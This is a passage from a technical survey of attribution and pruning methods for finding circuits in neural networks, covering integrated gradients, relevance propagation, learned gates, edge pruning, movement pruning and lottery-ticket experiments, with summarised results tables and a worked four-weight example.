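$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

For the function above, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct credit of 1. The credits always add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. In practice, the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

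The same formula works for weights, with zero as the baseline. Moving only one weight along the path gives exactly the effect of ablating it, but there is little point in this, because a single run with that weight set to zero gives the same number. Moving all the weights together takes little compute and divides the credit among them. In the product example, each of the three weights gets $\frac{1}{3}$, and the credits add up to the output of 1, whereas the weight-times-gradient scores add up to 3.

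However, an input can receive no credit and still be necessary. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the minimum of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients from zero gives $x_1$ all the credit because it is the smaller input along the whole path. Yet setting $x_2$ to zero would also reduce the output to zero. A circuit chosen by these credits could therefore omit a part it needs.

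Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022), in *SInGE*, adapted the idea to pruning neurons. They shrink a neuron's weights $W$ step by step, multiplying them by a factor $\mu$ slightly below 1, and add up the size of the weights times the size of the gradient at every step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \lVert\mu^k W\rVert\cdot\lVert\nabla F(\mu^k W)\rVert.$$

In a ten-class image classifier with 93.46% accuracy before pruning, some neurons had gradients that were small at first but rose sharply as the weights shrank. The network was then pruned according to several scores, without retraining.

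| Accuracy after removing | 75% of weights | 85% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 42.35 | 19.13 | 10.00 |
| Gradient | 77.68 | 28.31 | 10.00 |
| Magnitude times gradient | 92.36 | 90.28 | 10.00 |
| Integrated gradient | 93.01 | 91.90 | 77.20 |
| Integrated magnitude times gradient | 93.23 | 92.80 | 85.38 |

The product of magnitude and gradient did far better than either alone, and integration helped most when little of the network remained. With 90% pruned, only the integrated scores kept accuracy above chance. This is encouraging for circuits, which keep much less of the network, but the test measured accuracy over all ten classes, not faithfulness on one behaviour. The SInGE score also sums the absolute values of changes along the path, so changes that would cancel still count, and the score no longer equals the effect of ablation.

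### Relevance propagation

Another way to deal with unreliable gradients is to divide the output itself among the parts that produced it. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with a relevance score at the output and passes it back one layer at a time. If a unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$ and a weighted sum $z_j$, the connection from input $i$ receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i\,w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j,$$

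where $a_i$ is the activation and $w_{ij}$ the weight. This is the connection's share of the sum, and Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, use it as the score of the weight, averaged over a set of reference texts. They add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Replacing $R_j/z_j$ with the derivative of the output with respect to $z_j$ would turn the formula into weight times gradient.

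For the four-weight unit, the relevance scores again equal the contributions, so ranking them by size gives the same choices as Wanda. LRP differs from Wanda only when there are later layers, because a unit's relevance then reflects its effect on the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues criticise LRP because two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores. This is a serious flaw for scores on inputs. It matters less for scores on weights, because someone interpreting a network wants to know how that particular network computes its function, and because rescaling a ReLU unit leaves the LRP scores unchanged.

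Hatefi and colleagues first tested LRP for compression. They removed half of each unit's incoming weights in three language models, using 128 passages of web text as reference data, and did not retrain.

| Perplexity on WikiText | Original | Magnitude | Wanda | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 7.98 | 24.42 | 11.52 | 11.85 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.48 | 16.13 | 6.94 | 7.14 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.13 | 206.82 | 9.86 | 9.82 |

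LRP was far better than magnitude but no better overall than Wanda, which also had higher average accuracy on other tasks in all three models. On TinyLlama, LRP took about five seconds and 60 gigabytes of memory per passage, compared with one second and 5 gigabytes for Wanda. LRP improved with more data, reaching 11.35 on TinyLlama with 8,192 passages, but memory limited Wanda to 1,024. So tracing each weight's effect through the rest of the network brought little benefit for general compression.

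The results were different when Hatefi and colleagues looked for circuits for a single behaviour, the name-completion task, in OPT-125M, a small language model. They replaced the web text with six sets of 128 "John and Mary" sentences, scored the weights of the MLP layers, and tracked accuracy on the task as they removed more of those weights. LRP and Wanda both gave much smaller circuits than plain gradients did, and LRP gave the smallest.

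Part of LRP's advantage over Wanda may come from how the weights were grouped for ranking. Each score used the grouping that suited it best, so LRP ranked weights across all layers together and Wanda ranked them within each unit. When both had to rank within units, Wanda did better. But ranking within units cannot produce very small circuits, so a score that allows comparisons across layers is more useful for interpretation. All the methods did poorly at selecting attention heads.

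Hatefi and colleagues also compared scores on two kinds of text to find weights that matter mainly for one behaviour. They subtracted each component's relevance on prompts that led to toxic responses from its relevance on general text, then removed the components with the lowest differences. Removing 100 MLP neurons, about 0.3% of those in the layers they pruned, made the responses significantly less toxic without raising perplexity on WikiText. In a similar test, removing about 7,000 individual weights reduced repetitive text. They measured the improvement on the same prompts they had used to choose the components, so it may be smaller on new ones. With all the scores above, a weight needed for everything also scores highly for any particular behaviour, and the subtraction addresses this weakness.

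## Learning which parts to keep

The methods described so far score each weight separately and keep the highest-scoring ones. In the four-weight unit, whose full output is $2.3\,s$, none of these methods selects the best pair.

| Weights kept | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1, w_2$ | $2.3\,s$ | 0 |
| $w_1, w_3$ | $4.3\,s$ | 4 |
| $w_1, w_4$ | $-3.7\,s$ | 36 |
| $w_2, w_3$ | $6.0\,s$ | 13.69 |
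| $w_2, w_4$ | $-2.0\,s$ | 18.49 |
| $w_3, w_4$ | $0$ | 5.29 |

Magnitude selects $w_1$ and $w_3$, Wanda and the curvature score select $w_3$ and $w_4$, and a ranking by signed contribution selects $w_3$ and $w_2$. The right choice is $w_1$ and $w_2$, but only because $w_3$ and $w_4$ cancel, and no score for a single weight reflects that.

Finding such a pair means judging whole sets of weights. Four weights have only 16 possible sets, but a real network has far too many to try. The alternative is to attach a *gate* $z_i$ to each part, multiply the part by its gate, and train the gates while the network's own weights stay fixed. Training minimises

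$$L(z) + \lambda \sum_i z_i,$$

where $L(z)$ is the loss of the gated network on the task. If every gate is 0 or 1, the sum counts the parts kept, and $\lambda$ is the price of keeping one more.

With the error $E$ as the loss and a penalty of $\lambda$ for each weight kept, the penalized loss is $4\lambda$ for all four weights, $2\lambda$ for the pair $w_1, w_2$, and $0.09 + \lambda$ for $w_2$ alone. The size of the circuit therefore depends on $\lambda$: the pair gives the lowest penalized loss when $\lambda$ is below 0.09, $w_2$ alone does between 0.09 and 5.2, and keeping nothing does above 5.2.

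### Gradients through a yes-or-no gate

Gradient descent changes numbers gradually, but a gate that is either open or closed can only jump. Letting the gates take any value between 0 and 1 doesn't solve this. In the example, a small $\lambda$ would lead to a gate of about 0.575 on $w_3$ and closed gates on the rest, since $0.575 \times 4 = 2.3$. The penalty is then only $0.575\lambda$, less than for the correct pair. But the gate on $w_3$ rescales the weight instead of selecting it, just as Optimal Brain Surgeon did when it reset $w_3$ to 0.575. Rounding the gate up to 1 gives an error of 2.89.

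Random gates remove this loophole. Suppose gate $i$ is open with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. The average error is then

$$\Big(2.3 - \sum_i p_i c_i\Big)^2 + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,c_i^2.$$

The second term penalises probabilities between 0 and 1. With $p_3 = 0.575$ and the other gates closed, the first term is zero but the second is 3.91. For any loss, the average is linear in each $p_i$ when the other probabilities are fixed, so it reaches its minimum at $p_i = 0$ or $p_i = 1$.

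A random yes-or-no draw still has no useful derivative, so many methods use a *hard-concrete* gate, which is random but changes smoothly with a trainable number $\theta$. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, draw a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 and compute

$$S = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{U}{1-U} + \theta\Big)\right), \qquad Z = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2\,S - 0.1)\big).$$

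Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how sharp the gate is. The second formula stretches the range slightly beyond 0 and 1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so the gate $Z$ is often exactly 0 or 1. With $\beta = 2/3$, the probabilities are as follows.

| $\theta$ | Fully closed | Partly open | Fully open |
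|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 0 | 17% | 66% | 17% |
| 3 | 1% | 19% | 80% |

Because $U$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, the gradient can pass through both formulas to $\theta$ whenever the gate is partly open. The probability that a gate is not fully closed is $\sigma(\theta + \beta\log 11)$, and adding up these probabilities gives a smooth penalty on the expected number of parts kept. After training, a threshold sets each gate to 0 or 1.

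The other common solution is a step function with a *surrogate gradient*. The gate is open if its trainable number is above a threshold and closed otherwise, so the network always runs with a binary mask. A step function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth function instead. The simplest version, the straight-through estimator, uses a slope of 1. *SafeSeek* (2026), a method for finding the parts of a language model behind its safety behaviour, uses it for gates on weights, neurons, attention heads and whole layers.

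For either kind of gate, the derivative of the loss with respect to the gate is the weight times the weight's gradient. This is the first-order score from the previous section, but here training recomputes it as other gates close. In the full four-weight unit, the derivative is zero for every gate. Once $w_3$ is removed, the output is $-1.7\,s$ and the derivative for the gate on $w_4$ is 32, which strongly pushes that gate to close. Closing it reduces the error from 16 to 0.

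Training may not get that far. Removing any single weight from the full unit raises the error, so a search that starts there and changes one gate at a time may never reach the pair. Such a search can also get stuck keeping only $w_3$, because adding any other weight or removing $w_3$ raises the error above 2.89. The result can therefore depend on where the gates start and how fast they change.

### Gates on weights and neurons

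Cao and colleagues developed *subnetwork probing* to find out whether Google's language model BERT learns grammar from ordinary text. The usual test is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations, but the probe may succeed by learning the task itself. Cao and colleagues instead trained gates on BERT's existing weights, together with a simple output layer.

As a control, they repeated the test on a BERT with random weights. A good method should score high on the trained model and low on the random one. For comparison, they also tested fine-tuning, which retrains all the weights, and a probe with one hidden layer.

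| Score on trained / random model | Gates | Probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.39 / 71.53 | 90.25 / 69.16 | 95.69 / 84.42 |
| Sentence structure | 86.86 / 39.84 | 76.65 / 42.81 | 89.93 / 74.48 |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 87.94 / 30.83 | 84.80 / 53.25 | 93.68 / 70.08 |

The gates did better than the probe on the trained model in all three tasks. On the random model, they scored clearly lower than the probe only for names, and slightly higher for parts of speech. When the experimenters kept BERT's word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them, the gates and the probe scored about the same. So the control supports the method, but less consistently than the results on the trained model do.

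These results come from gates on whole neurons. Cao and colleagues also varied the size of the parts, from one gate per weight to one gate for each of 72 weight matrices. Even 72 yes-or-no choices were enough for high accuracy on parts of speech and sentence structure, so a circuit chosen with few gates is not necessarily small.

The masks showed where BERT handles each task. The subnetwork kept for parts of speech was in the lowest layers, the one for sentence structure was higher up, and the one for names was higher still. In a BERT with randomised layers, the subnetworks were spread evenly across its layers. But Gao and colleagues note that the circuits this method finds in ordinary dense models are too large to interpret directly.

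### Gates on edges

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) puts a gate on each edge to select single connections instead of whole nodes. An edge here is the path from the output of one attention head or MLP to the input of a later one, so it involves many weights, whereas an edge in Gao and colleagues' work is a single weight.

For each prompt, they prepare a corrupted version with a different correct answer. If $y_j$ is the output of part $j$ on the original prompt and $\tilde y_j$ its output on the corrupted one, part $i$ receives

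$$\sum_j \big(z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\big).$$

Closing a gate is therefore resample ablation of one connection. Each part now receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store those outputs separately instead of adding them into one residual stream, which takes more memory. The loss is the KL divergence from the full model's predictions. An added penalty pushes the sparsity towards a target that rises during training, rather than penalizing each edge by a fixed amount. Reaching high sparsity with edge gates alone was hard, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a second gate on each part's output that can remove all of that part's outgoing edges at once.

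"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" compares Edge Pruning with two earlier methods on GPT-2 small. ACDC tries removing one edge at a time and makes the removal permanent if the predictions change by less than a threshold. Edge attribution patching (EAP) ranks all edges by a first-order estimate. The results below are for the name-completion task with 96.6% of edges removed.

| | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
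|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random gives a KL divergence of 0.69, so only Edge Pruning found a circuit better than guessing by this measure. It matched ACDC's most comparable circuit with 2.65 times fewer edges. The advantage was much smaller on two simpler tasks, one of which used a single sentence template. This is consistent with single-edge estimates failing mainly when edges interact in complicated ways. The comparison is fairer than most because Bhaskar and colleagues evaluated the circuits on examples they had not used to find them.

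They also tested Edge Pruning on two small transformers, including the one that computes the proportion of x's. Both were compiled from written programs, so the correct circuits were known. The method recovered every edge of both circuits and added none.

The largest test used CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion weights and 3.87 million edges, on expressions such as "(True and False) or True". Bhaskar and colleagues found one circuit for prompts with an instruction and another for prompts with three solved examples. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs.

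| | Edges | Circuit's accuracy | Full model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 82.00% |
| Solved examples | 1,464 | 87.25% | 89.25% |

The circuits share 653 edges, which alone reach 72.5% accuracy with the instruction and 68.25% with the solved examples. This suggests that the model handles both kinds of prompt in largely the same way. But a thousand edges between whole heads and MLPs are too many to interpret, and Bhaskar and colleagues could offer only a tentative account of one small region.

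### Gates on nodes

To find circuits in their weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues put gates on the smallest available nodes: individual MLP units, attention channels, and channels through which a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each gate has a trainable number between −1 and 1, and a step function opens the gate when that number is positive. The backward pass replaces the step function's slope with that of a sigmoid. A closed gate mean-ablates its node at every token of every prompt.

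Training minimises the task's cross-entropy plus a penalty for each open node. Afterwards, a search over the number of nodes finds the smallest circuit that reaches the target loss. When the model chooses between two tokens, the usual target of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct one. The results depend heavily on settings such as the size of the penalty and the learning rate, so Gao and colleagues ran 256 trials for every combination of model and task. The early trials usually gave poor circuits.

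Gao and colleagues compared circuits found by learning a mask with circuits made of the nodes that had the highest gradient-based scores. The learned masks gave much smaller circuits at every target loss they tried. This is the most direct evidence in favour of learning the mask, because the comparison used the same model, tasks and required loss. They also tried hard-concrete gates for pruning, but could not get better results than with the step function.

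At every target loss, circuits in the dense models had 16 times as many edges as circuits in the sparse models. The gates select nodes, and a circuit's edges are all the nonzero weights between the selected nodes. A dense model has far more of these weights for the same number of nodes, so part of the difference may come from how the models are built rather than from the sparse models dividing the computation more simply among their nodes.

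The search often leaves in a few nodes that hardly affect the loss, which the researchers removed by hand from the three circuits they studied closely. For a circuit that tracks how deeply brackets are nested, they also rescaled two activations so that they could drop redundant parts. They warn that such rescaling can hide real complexity. The automatic procedure similarly rescales and shifts the circuit's final logits to correct its confidence, and they are unsure whether this is justified. They would prefer to prune edges directly.

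Gates at several levels can shorten the search. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) puts gates on whole blocks and on the neurons inside them, and closing a block's gate turns off all of its neurons.

### Movement pruning

All the methods above leave the network's weights as they were. Sanh, Wolf and Rush (2020), in *Movement Pruning*, train the weights and the mask together while fine-tuning a model for a new task. Each weight has a score that adds up, over the training steps $t$,

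$$S_i = -\sum_t w_i^{(t)}\,g_i^{(t)},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss. The mask keeps the weights with the highest scores. Each term is the first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise if the weight were removed at that step. It is positive when gradient descent pushes the weight away from zero and negative when it pushes the weight towards zero.

If a weight stays in the network and plain gradient descent changes it in small steps, the sum is proportional to the change in $w_i^2$. A weight that shrinks from 0.9 to 0.7 therefore gets a negative score and one that grows from 0.05 to 0.2 gets a positive score, whereas ranking by magnitude would put the first weight higher.

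The difference matters because fine-tuning changes most weights very little. A weight that was small before fine-tuning will still be small afterwards, so with magnitude pruning, the choice of which weights to remove is practically made before training on the new task begins. Sanh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on three tasks and kept 3% of the weights in its main layers.

| | Full BERT | Magnitude | Hard-concrete gates | Movement | Soft movement |
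|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions (F1) | 88.1 | 54.5 | 73.3 | 76.3 | 79.9 |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another (accuracy) | 84.5 | 68.9 | 75.1 | 76.1 | 79.0 |
| Spotting duplicate questions (accuracy) | 91.4 | 72.1 | 86.5 | 85.6 | 89.3 |

Soft movement pruning keeps every weight whose score is above a threshold, instead of a fixed share of the weights, and adds a penalty that pushes the scores down. It was the best method on all three tasks, except when more than 70% of the weights were kept, where magnitude pruning did best. So movement pruning is most useful at the low densities that circuits require. The surviving weights included both large and small ones, but few were very close to zero.

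Fine-tuning also changes the surviving weights, so these results don't show that movement finds the weights a finished model already uses. The score measures what the weights are becoming useful for, so it is more helpful for adapting a model than for explaining it.

### When a skill has no parts of its own

A mask can separate a skill from the rest of the network only if the two use different parts. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested this in small networks trained on strings of bits. Some bits selected a subtask, which was to compute whether the number of ones in certain other positions was odd or even. The subtasks formed two unrelated families.

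Michaud and colleagues ablated each neuron to measure its effect on one family's hardest task, removed the neurons with the smallest effects, and briefly retrained the network on that task. They pruned as far as they could while still recovering 98% accuracy. In many networks, retraining could also restore some of the ability on the other family, even though the same amount of training was not enough to learn either task from scratch. The two skills evidently shared neurons, but the amount of sharing varied between training runs, and in some networks pruning separated the skills cleanly.

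The skills became separable after further training with a *group lasso* penalty, which adds up the overall size of each neuron's weights:

$$R = \sum_{\text{neurons } g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} w_i^2}.$$

The penalty pushes whole neurons towards zero. After training with it, Michaud and colleagues could prune further, and the other skill did not come back at any level of pruning. But the penalty changes the network, so the resulting circuit is partly a product of the method.

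They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model from Meta, to keep its ability to predict Python code. Removing the parts with the lowest first-order scores did less damage at first than removing random parts, but further training closed the gap. The scores predicted the measured effects of ablation well for neurons, with a correlation of 0.80 between the logarithms of the two, but the correlation was only 0.05 for channels of the residual stream. The retraining result shows mainly what a damaged model can relearn, so it doesn't rule out that some neurons matter more for Python than others.

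Michaud and colleagues scored parts one at a time, and they acknowledge that a better search might separate the skills. A trained mask could well do so if the problem is interactions between neurons. But if two skills use the same neuron, no mask over neurons can keep one skill and remove the other.

### What the objective rewards

The objective rewards any small set of parts that performs the task, whether or not the full network performs it that way. The pair $w_1, w_2$ has zero error because the two largest contributions in the unit, which it leaves out, cancel each other. If the third and fourth inputs vary independently on other data, the pair no longer matches the unit, and training the gates would not have revealed this.

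A loss that depends only on the final answer allows even more masks. Suppose only the sign of the unit's output matters, and it determines whether the next quotation mark is double or single. Then ten of the 16 masks give the right answer every time, including $w_1$ alone and $w_3$ alone, but only two, the pair and the full unit, reproduce the output exactly.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, also found that different sets of edges can work in GPT-2. They trained a mask over edges for the name-completion task, then a second with an added penalty for reusing edges from the first. Both circuits gave the right name every time. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Even without the extra penalty, 20 runs from different random starts produced circuits that averaged 987 edges each but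 had only 20 edges in common.

Both circuits also seemed necessary. Removing either circuit's edges from the full network reduced accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing. Yet the network without the first circuit still contained 93% of the second, which performs perfectly alone. Either the few edges the circuits share are crucial, or the thousands of edges outside both circuits interfere when the first is missing. The four-weight unit shows how such interference can occur, since adding $w_3$ to the perfect pair raises its error from 0 to 16.

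Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many mechanisms for the same task. Their own tests of Edge Pruning show that the choice of objective explains at least part of this variety. They measured overlap as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of the two circuits. When the loss measured only task performance, the two least similar circuits for name completion had an overlap of 0.06. When the loss was the KL divergence from the full model's predictions, the lowest overlap rose to 0.34, because matching the whole distribution leaves the mask less freedom than getting one answer right. These circuits were also larger, with about 500 edges instead of 320.

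Bhaskar and colleagues, who used the KL divergence, ran Edge Pruning from 12 random starts on each of three tasks. On each task, the circuits matched the model about equally well, but any two typically had an overlap of only 0.5 to 0.7. Removing an edge that mattered in the full model also damaged the circuit. But some edges mattered only in the circuit, perhaps because it had lost the full model's backups for them. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore advise checking anything learned from a circuit on the full model.

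## What pruning and lottery-ticket experiments show about the criteria

Most experiments that compare selection rules come from research on compression and training, not from interpretability. Some involve thousands of trained networks, and many favour magnitude. But nearly all train the network further after pruning, so they don't measure what an interpreter needs to know.

### How to find a lottery ticket

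A trained network often keeps its accuracy after losing 90% of its weights. But if researchers train the same sparse network from new random weights, it usually ends up less accurate than the original. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) instead reset each surviving weight to its original starting value.

1. Give the network random initial weights $w_0$.
2. Train it, which produces the final weights $w_T$.
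3. Remove the weights with the smallest $|w_T|$ in each layer. This gives a mask $m$.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their values in $w_0$.
5. Train this subnetwork alone, with the mask fixed, and compare it with the full network.

The lottery-ticket experiments produced very sparse networks by repeating the pruning cycle, removing about 20% of the remaining weights each time. After $n$ rounds, roughly $0.8^n$ of the weights are left, which is 3.5% after 15 rounds.

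The main test used Lenet, a network with 266,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The subnetwork with 21.1% of the weights learned fastest, reaching its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Accuracy was highest with 13.5% of the weights, over 0.3 percentage points above the full network's, and fell back to the full network's level with 3.6%. In three small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, the best subnetworks were 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the full networks.

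The starting values were essential. With the same masks but new random weights, Lenet's accuracy fell below the original network's when 21.1% of the weights remained, rather than 2.9% with the original starting values. Frankle and Carbin suggest that training may select a well-initialised subset of the weights and mainly train that. If so, the ticket would be the part of the network responsible for its performance, and so very interesting to anyone trying to interpret it. But they present this as an untested conjecture, and later results give little support for this view of tickets.

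### Rewinding to an early training step

The procedure failed on deeper networks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, made it work by resetting the weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values, which is called *rewinding*. They then removed 80% of the weights of ResNet-50, a much larger image classifier, and matched the full network's accuracy on ImageNet.

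In a second paper, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, studied when rewinding is necessary. They made two copies of a network at training step $k$ and trained each on the same data in a different random order, which gave final weights $W_1$ and $W_2$. They then measured the error of the networks on the straight line between the two,

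$$W(\alpha) = \alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha)W_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

A network counts as *stable* if the highest error on the line is less than 2 points above the average error of the two ends. The order of the data then no longer affects which region of low error the network reaches.

| Network | Accuracy lost when resetting to step 0 | Point at which the subnetwork becomes stable |
|---|---|---|
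| ResNet-20 | 3.2 points | 0.8% of training |
| VGG-16 | 2.8 points | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.4 points | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.4 points | 3.5% |

None of these subnetworks beat the same mask with new random weights by more than 0.3 points when their weights were reset to step 0. All four matched the full network when they were rewound to about the point where they became stable, but random subnetworks of the same size never did.

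So in larger networks the original starting values are not enough, at least with standard training. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, could reset large networks all the way to the start by using a more stable training method. But they found that tickets retrain to the same regions as the full network, and concluded that nobody could have found these tickets without training the full network first, so the mask contains information from the end of training.

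The same initial weights can also lead to different masks. *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning* (2021) describes networks trained several times from the same initial weights, with only the order of the data changed. Magnitude pruning removed some weights in some runs but not in others. This is not a problem if the goal is to find a trainable subnetwork, since many may work. But an interpreter has to explain a particular trained network, and can't substitute the mask from another run.

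### Nine rules for choosing the mask

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, repeated the lottery-ticket procedure with different rules in step 3. Each rule scores the weights using their initial and final values, $w_0$ and $w_T$, and keeps the highest-scoring ones in each layer.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Large final | $\lvert w_T\rvert$ |
| Small final | $-\lvert w_T\rvert$ |
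| Large initial | $\lvert w_0\rvert$ |
| Small initial | $-\lvert w_0\rvert$ |
| Large initial and final | $\min(\alpha\lvert w_T\rvert,\ \lvert w_0\rvert)$ |
| Small initial and final | $-\max(\alpha\lvert w_T\rvert,\ \lvert w_0\rvert)$ |
| Magnitude increase | $\lvert w_T\rvert - \lvert w_0\rvert$ |
| Movement | $\lvert w_T - w_0\rvert$ |
| Random | 0 for every weight, with ties broken at random |

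The constant $\alpha$ makes initial and final sizes comparable. "Large final" is ordinary magnitude pruning. "Movement" here is the distance between a weight's initial and final values, not the score used in movement pruning. The main rules can give different results with as few as three weights.

| Initial value | Final value | Large final | Magnitude increase | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.35 | **0.35** | −0.15 | 0.15 |
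| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.20** | 0.20 |
| −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | **0.40** |

Zhou and colleagues tested the rules on LeNet and three small convolutional networks (Conv2, Conv4 and Conv6). "Large final" and "magnitude increase" were the best overall, with "magnitude increase" slightly more accurate on Conv2 and Conv4. "Movement" and "large initial and final" could also match or exceed the full network's accuracy. The rules that kept small weights did worse than random selection.

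This is good evidence that magnitude is better than chance and that it isn't the only rule that works. Every rule in the table uses only the weights, not the activations or gradients on any particular input, so the results don't compare magnitude with contribution. Magnitude increase also requires the network's initial weights, which someone interpreting the network may not have.

Zhou and colleagues then varied the starting values of the weights that remain after pruning. Networks given new random values from the original distribution trained poorly, as Frankle and Carbin had found, but they trained much better if each new value had the same sign as the original. They also trained well when every remaining weight in a layer was set to $+a$ or $-a$ to match its original sign, where $a$ is the standard deviation of that layer's initial weights. In these small networks, a ticket's starting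 values therefore mattered mainly through their signs.

The paper also examines why removed weights should be set to zero. Freezing them at their initial values instead usually made the subnetworks perform worse. Zero worked best for weights that had shrunk during training. Suppose a weight starts at 0.30 and ends at 0.02. Magnitude pruning sets it to zero, which is much closer to its trained value than 0.30 is. Applying the mask therefore does part of the training before the subnetwork itself is trained. To check this, the experimenters froze removed weights at zero if they had moved towards zero, and at their initial values otherwise. This matched the original procedure at moderate sparsity and beat it at high sparsity. Doing the reverse was worse than choosing at random which removed weights to set to zero.

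### Masks that create a behaviour

If masking is a form of training, a mask might improve an untrained network. Zhou and colleagues applied masks to randomly initialised networks and measured accuracy without training any weights. Guessing gives about 10% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The ordinary large-final mask gave nearly 40% on MNIST. A mask that kept large final weights only if they still had their initial sign gave about 80% on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10. When they also replaced the initial weights with $+a$ or $-a$, accuracy rose to 86% and 41%. They use the term *supermasks* for masks that raise an untrained network's accuracy above chance.

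Masks trained directly did far better. The last step in the table below multiplies each layer's weights by the ratio of total weights to kept weights, to make up for the missing ones.

| Accuracy (%) | Best simple rule | Trained mask | Trained mask, rescaled | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet (MNIST) | 86.3 | 96.4 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| Conv2 (CIFAR-10) | 37.4 | 66.3 | 66.0 | 69.2 |
| Conv4 (CIFAR-10) | 39.7 | 66.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
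| Conv6 (CIFAR-10) | 41.0 | 65.4 | 76.5 | 78.3 |

The first three columns use weights of $+a$ and $-a$. All these networks could do almost as well without trained weights as with them. The effect also occurs in larger networks. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) reports that a later experiment found a subnetwork of an untrained Wide ResNet-50 that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet. There is also a proof that, for any given target network, a sufficiently large random network contains subnetworks that approximate it, so pruning alone can produce an approximation of the target.

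An untrained network has no mechanism for recognising digits. If a mask makes it recognise them, the skill came from the search for the mask, which determined which random products are added up. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a working subnetwork as an explanation.

The four-weight unit can show the same thing. Its full output is $2.3\,s$, which always has the same sign as the signal. But four of its 16 masks always give an output with the opposite sign. Keeping only $w_4$, for example, gives $-4.0\,s$. Someone searching for a subnetwork that inverts the signal would find one made only of original weights at their original values, even though the full unit never inverts the signal.

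The more masks a search can choose from, the more easily it can create a skill just by selecting weights. Keeping half of Lenet's 266,000 weights allows about $2^{266{,}000}$ possible masks. Keeping only 100 allows about $2^{1{,}280}$, which is still a huge number but gives the search far less freedom. A very small circuit that works is therefore better evidence than a large one that the network already had the skill. The random-weight control in the subnetwork probing experiments on BERT tests directly whether the search can create the skill.

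### Does it matter which weights a layer keeps?

Since tickets require training the full network first, several researchers tried to choose the mask before any training. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) compared magnitude with three other scores. SNIP uses weight times gradient. GraSP uses second derivatives to keep the gradients large after pruning. SynFlow is essentially the path magnitude score described earlier, applied in many small steps. The table gives the highest sparsity at which two of the scores still matched the full network after training.

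| | Random, before training | SynFlow, before training | SNIP, before training | Magnitude, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 20% | 59% | 59% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 20% | 79% | 89.3% | 96.5% |

On two other networks, no score applied before training matched the full network at higher sparsities than random pruning did. No score was best everywhere, and magnitude was surprisingly competitive even though untrained weights contain no information about the task.

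In the study's most useful test, the experimenters shuffled each mask at random within each layer, so that every layer kept the same number of weights but not the same ones. If a score had identified important connections, this should have lowered accuracy. For all four scores, accuracy stayed the same or improved. Drawing new initial weights did not change accuracy either. For GraSP, even keeping the weights it ranked as *least* important gave the same accuracy.

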